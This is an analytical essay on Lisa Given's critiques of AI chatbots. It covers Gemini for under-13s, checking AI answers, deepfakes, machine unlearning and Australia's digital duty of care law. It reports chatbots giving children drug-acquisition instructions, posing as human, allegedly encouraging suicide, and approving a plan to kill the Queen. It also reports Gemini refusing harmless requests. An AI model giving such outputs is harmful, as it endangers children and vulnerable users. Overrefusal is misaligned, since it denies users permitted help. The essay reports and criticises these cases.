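Given's most practical objection to the children's chatbot was that Google planned to switch it on by default. It would reach children through Family Link, Google's system for parent-supervised accounts, and parents who didn't want it would have to turn it off. In Lavoipierre's *Google AI Chatbot Gemini to Be Available for Australian Children Under 13* (2025), she told the ABC that this was "unusual". She said it relied on parents or children having the skill to find the controls, and that they might do so only after something had gone wrong. RNZ's *Google rolls out its Gemini chatbot to Kiwi kids* (2025) confirms that the rollout was automatic in New Zealand that June.

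Google has since reversed the default that Given's article described. By July 2026, Google's guide for parents stated that a parent must enable Gemini before a child under 13 can use it, and that Google emails the parent when the child first activates it.

Lisa Given wrote that children may believe a chatbot's false information, and may think they are dealing with a real person, because chatbots copy the social niceties that feeling rules require. In an April 2025 email, quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), Google similarly asked parents to remind children that Gemini "isn't human". Google's current guide adds that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual and can sound overly encouraging. Extra filters for minors are meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have emotions.

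Those filters seem to work reasonably well. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the chatbot clearly tells children it is a computer, not a friend. But that addresses only half of Given's worry. Adults in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated the accuracy of answers they knew came from a language model, and there is no obvious reason for children to judge accuracy better.

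The chatbot's answers are also hard for children to read, a problem Given didn't mention. On average they read at a level between the American 10th and 11th grades, which suits pupils of about 16, and only one in four fell below eighth grade. The chatbot gave a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old the same responses. Children who can't follow an answer can't compare it with another source.

Given also warned that filters could block useful material. For example, blocking the word "breasts" to keep out sexual content might stop a child from reading about puberty. Common Sense Media found other cases where filters were too strict, and some where they were too lax. Gemini refused to say where to get caffeine or to write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it gave children's test accounts specific instructions for obtaining marijuana, ecstasy and LSD. The testers found such content without trying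 to trick the system, so this may be a bigger problem than tech-savvy children getting around the controls, which also concerned Given.

Common Sense Media rates Gemini for under-13s "High Risk" and recommends that children aged 6 to 12 use chatbots only under close supervision. Researchers typed the prompts in its tests, so the results show what the product will output, but not what children believe or how often a child would see the worst answers.

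### Children and Google's products in late 2026

Given compared Gemini with search and treated search as safer. In July 2026 Common Sense Media ranked them the other way around. It gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its lowest grade, "Unacceptable Risk", partly because parents could turn off Gemini but not the AI features in Google Search. The grade also reflected how those features behaved on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments that researchers gave it. AI Overviews played "Never Have I Ever" with the 11-year-old's account as though it had lived a human life that included one-night stands. Both features sometimes referred users with signs of an eating disorder to a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. The helpline had belonged to NEDA, the charity behind Tessa. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after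 safety report slams its safeguards*, reports that Google disputed the findings. Common Sense Media's institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

The argument over defaults resumed that August, when Google turned on Gemini for students of all ages in Classroom, its software for managing schoolwork. Gemini had previously been on by default only for those aged 18 and over. Torney notes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that the change applied only where schools had already given students access to the Gemini app or a related tool, but several administrators learned of it only afterwards. Google backed down on 3 November, announcing that Gemini and Google Search would both stay off for school students' accounts until an administrator turned them on, according to SmarterArticles' *Google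 Gemini in Classrooms* (2026).

At home, parents can still only allow Gemini or block it, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits*, although Google appears to be working on daily limits. Gemini also can't tell parents what a child has discussed with it, but Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found signs that alerts about self-harm are in development. Brooks (2026), in *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*, describes an assistant that Google launched on 1 December. It runs on Gemini and lets parents change Family Link settings by asking for what they want, which might help with the problem of skill that Given raised.

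Family Link covers only part of what children use. *From homework to heartache*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, summarises a survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 78% had used an AI assistant, most commonly ChatGPT.

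## What Given asks of users, developers and governments

Given ended her March 2023 article for The Conversation by advising readers to ask questions and verify answers with independent sources, be sceptical of content they come across, and discuss AI openly with people they know. She called fact-checking "our main defence", which leaves most of the work to users. In later articles she also asked the Australian government to put legal duties on technology companies.

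### Checking one answer

Given advises checking whether the source a chatbot cites exists, whether the answer presents it fairly, and whether important details are missing. If a chatbot says that nearly two-thirds of ChatGPT's academic citations are fabricated or inaccurate, and cites the Deakin study, a search for the title will show within seconds that the study exists. Its abstract gives the same figure, so most readers would stop there. But the figure in the abstract is wrong, which readers would notice only if they opened the paper and did the sum.

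The omissions matter more. A reader who doesn't know that the Deakin team tested a single older model without search might expect the same failure rate from a current chatbot. An answer that left this out would mislead even though its source is real and contains the claim. People often turn to a chatbot because they lack the time and knowledge of the field needed to spot such an omission.

The word "independent" in Given's tip also rules out some easy checks, such as asking a second chatbot. Both chatbots may have learned from or retrieved the same web pages, so their agreement is weak evidence.

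### Spotting deepfakes

Given's second tip covers images as well as text. In 2023 she suggested asking whether a suspect image seems too "perfect" to be real, looking for inconsistent details, and running a reverse image search. Her *Here's what to look out for so you don't get scammed* (March 2025) extends this advice to health scams that use deepfakes, which are altered images, videos or voice recordings of real people. In December 2024, for example, Diabetes Victoria warned of videos that falsely showed experts from a Melbourne research institute promoting a diabetes supplement.

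She passes on eSafety's advice that viewers look for blurring, odd skin, glitches, changes in lighting, badly synced sound, unnatural blinking and gaps in the story. They should also consider whether they would expect the person to say such a thing or be in such a place. She also passes on the *British Medical Journal*'s advice to contact the person who appears to endorse the product, question the claims in a public comment, report the account, and encourage others to consult health professionals.

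Given's 2023 article casts some doubt on the visual checks. She wrote that spelling mistakes once gave away email scams and extra fingers gave away generated images, but that improvements were making fakes harder to tell from the real thing. Her second DALL-E 2 cat image had few visible flaws even then. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, which was not reliably better than guessing. A list of flaws could even mislead a viewer who finds none of them and concludes that the video is real.

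Checks on context should remain useful for longer, because they don't depend on the quality of the fake. But they can fail when the endorsement is plausible, as when a diabetes expert appears to recommend a diabetes product. Contacting the supposed endorser is the strongest check on the list, but probably the one the fewest people will use. Reporting works only if the platform acts. When Facebook users reported deepfake advertisements in which the science broadcaster Karl Kruszelnicki seemed to be selling pills, Facebook told some of them that the advertisements did not violate its standards.

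### Do people check?

Most users don't seem to check AI answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked a link in the AI summary on about 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Some had no reason to check a trivial answer, and others may have checked elsewhere, but few can have compared the summary with its sources.

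Trust seems to reduce checking further. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and it can't show whether their confidence or their level of critical thinking came first.

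If chatbots become more accurate, it may be quite reasonable for users to check their answers less. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, gets 20 wrong answers and checks half of all the answers. If a check always exposes an error, the user misses about 10 errors. With a better model that gives only 5 wrong answers, the user would miss at most 5, even without checking any. But a careful user who stops checking would be worse off. Someone who checked 90% of the answers would miss about 2 errors with the worse model, but 5 with the better one if they no longer checked. Lawyers and researchers who have always looked up every reference are in roughly this position when they start to feel that it is a waste of time.

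The calculation also favors the better model because it assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Search has removed many invented references, which a quick lookup exposes, but many real references that don't support the claim remain. People may also trust a more accurate chatbot with more important questions.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) give another reason for caution. They collected 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. A user who tests a chatbot with a few easy questions will usually see only correct answers, and may think it is more reliable than it is. The figures don't carry over to citations,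 since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But they do suggest that users could add a simple step to Given's first tip and ask the same question again in different words. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong, though an answer that stays the same may also be wrong.

### Plans for mistakes at work

Given's third tip is partly for organisations. She says those considering AI tools should plan how to manage inaccuracies and how to be open about using the tools in what they publish. She doesn't say what such a plan should contain, but the case of Tessa suggests it should at least specify who must approve a change to the software.

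Many workplaces were still far from this two years later. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. More than half had presented AI-generated work as their own, so colleagues who received it had no particular reason to check it.

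They may have had a motive for hiding it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Because disclosure helps readers but lowers their trust in the writer, asking writers to be transparent probably won't work unless an employer or publisher requires it of everyone.

### Brian Hood and machine unlearning

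Advice to users does little for a person whom a chatbot defames, because only the people who receive the false answer can check it. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn in Victoria, learned that ChatGPT's answers described him as a convicted criminal, when he had been a whistleblower in a bribery scandal. He threatened to sue OpenAI, and his complaint made headlines around the world in April 2023.

*Learn to forget?*, Boyle's December 2023 report for the news agency AFP, describes what followed. Hood said that OpenAI "weren't particularly helpful". A new version of the software did not repeat the falsehood, which largely settled the matter, but Hood never received an explanation. A defamation claim might have been hard to prove because it was unclear how many people had seen the statement or whether ChatGPT gave everyone the same answer.

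A developer can't delete Brian Hood from a language model the way a search engine deletes a page from its index, because the model has no separate entry for him. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove such information by other means. One common method is to train a finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text but performs as well as before on everything else. Given told AFP that "the ability to remove data from training sets is a critical aspect moving forward". She cautioned that a solution could be a long way off, because so much was unknown about how models worked and even about which data they had been trained on. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, said that unlearning wasn't useless but that there were "more important and urgent topics", such as making algorithms learn faster and retrieve facts more efficiently.

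Given's caution has held up well. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had supposedly unlearned some material and stored their numbers at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. Models treated with methods meant to preserve their other abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before this step and 83% after it, so much of the material had been hidden rather than removed.

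Removing material before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the subject. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, and a chatbot with search adds new text to its prompt whenever it searches. Companies also can't use filtering to fix models they have already trained.

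Deletion may be the wrong remedy for Hood's problem anyway. Even if ChatGPT's training text contained no statement that he was a criminal, true reports that put his name beside the word "bribery" could have been enough to produce the false claim, and deleting those reports would remove the facts that cleared him. OpenAI seems to have used a cruder fix. Edwards (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, reported that the chatbot broke off with an error when it was about to produce the name Brian Hood. This blocks true statements about him as well as false ones.

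LeCun's priorities seem better on this point, because retrieving facts has reduced false answers more than unlearning has. Unlearning still matters for privacy and copyright, where people often object to output that is accurate. Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh University told AFP that unlearning would not settle who is responsible when an algorithm causes harm, which is a legal question.

### From high-risk AI to a digital duty of care

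Given first wrote about regulating AI by its level of risk in "Australia plans to regulate 'high-risk' AI. Here's how to do that successfully", an article of 18 January 2024 listed in Given's *Podcasts, Conversation Articles & Other Publications*. A general chatbot is hard to place in such a scheme because the same program might tell a pupil when a museum opened and a patient how much of a drug to take.

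In September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which recommended ten safeguards. Given's media interviews page lists an item from that month headed "New Australian AI safety standard lacks teeth, say RMIT experts". The government also proposed mandatory rules for high-risk uses, but dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied mainly on existing law.

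By then Given was arguing for a digital duty of care, a legal duty on technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm from their services. The government announced one in November 2024. The title of her article that month called it "a good idea – if it can be enforced". In March 2025 she wrote that deepfake health advice made such a law necessary. That May, she called for it urgently in response to Google's plans for Gemini, which Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s did not cover. She argued that the duty would make companies deal with harmful content "at source", while the ban left parents playing "whack-a-mole" with each new product.

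*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. The duty was not yet in force in early December. The draft published in September, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Government, 2026), had the duty starting a year after royal assent. If Parliament kept that timetable, companies have until at least late 2027 before it applies.

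The draft required a company to ensure "a safe online environment", so far as reasonably practicable. To judge what is practicable, a company must weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of reducing it and the effect on privacy. It must assess its risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could create new ones. It must act on what it finds and give the assessment to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the version the Senate passed as requiring "appropriate action" for the same purpose.

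### Would the duty cover a false answer?

The law covers chatbots. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), an issues paper from May, listed them among the services it would capture, and Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* names chatbot providers in its account of the law that passed. However, the September draft defined a safe environment for adults by a list of serious harms, including sexual abuse, threats, harassment, terrorism, illicit drug use, and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or crime. The list did not include false information, although the minister could add categories.

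That list would probably cover only some of the cases Given has written about. Replika's approval of a plan to kill the Queen would probably count as encouraging a crime. Dundas Lawyers, an Australian firm, give a similar example in *Gavalas v Google*, filed in California in March 2026 by a man who alleges that Gemini told his son to kill himself. ChatGPT's list of books that Given didn't write would not count. On its face, the false claim about Hood wouldn't count either, because the harassment category requires an intention to cause serious harm. Tessa's diet advice might count if a child received it, because the separate list for children includes instruction in disordered eating, but Sharon Maxwell, who reported the advice, was an adult.

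The deepfake doctors are the most awkward case because Given cited them as a reason to have the law, yet a video used to sell adults a useless supplement doesn't obviously fit any category in the draft. The review that first recommended the duty proposed requiring companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms in general, which would have suited her purpose better.

The duty could still cover false answers, because risk assessments must identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks". A company that prints a warning about mistakes under every answer would struggle to argue that mistakes are unforeseeable. In an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the legal researcher Michael Davis says the obligation to manage risks could conceivably extend to any kind of risk, but he thinks the narrow definition of a safe environment will limit it in practice.

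Parliament responded to a concern close to Given's about how chatbots talk to people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, the government accepted an amendment in October against chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships. The wording wouldn't cover an apology that makes a child believe a wrong answer. Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots* explains that industry codes already required chatbots to prevent sexually explicit and self-harm conversations with minors. The new law replaces those codes.

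### Objections and enforcement

Opponents mainly object that the law threatens free speech. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* argued that the September draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and had inadequate safeguards for journalism. According to ABC News' *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026), an Associated Press report, the US ambassador said that large fines for "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and complained of the burden on American companies. On the speech objection, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the law lets Australians decide what they see by allowing them to opt out of algorithmic feeds.

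The speech objection would be much stronger against a law that punished false answers, which Given's argument seems to need. A regulator would have to decide what is false, and companies might respond by making chatbots refuse any question on which experts disagree. Davis objects instead that the actual law is too narrow, and omits risks to elections and fundamental rights that European law includes. He also expects its list of harmful material to keep companies focused on taking content down. Removal makes little sense for a chatbot, which writes each answer afresh, so the company has to change the model, its filters or the way it searches.

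Given's reservation was about enforcement, and the final law is strong on paper. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, got the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. They also won people a right to sue for damages, which Information Age reports will extend to AI services. But large fines don't help a regulator that can't see what is going wrong. Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) argue that the duty's success depends on its scope and on whether outsiders can "observe, evaluate and challenge platform behaviour over time". The table of contents in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists provisions on access to data for research. These will be hard to apply to chatbots, because conversations are private and answers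 vary.
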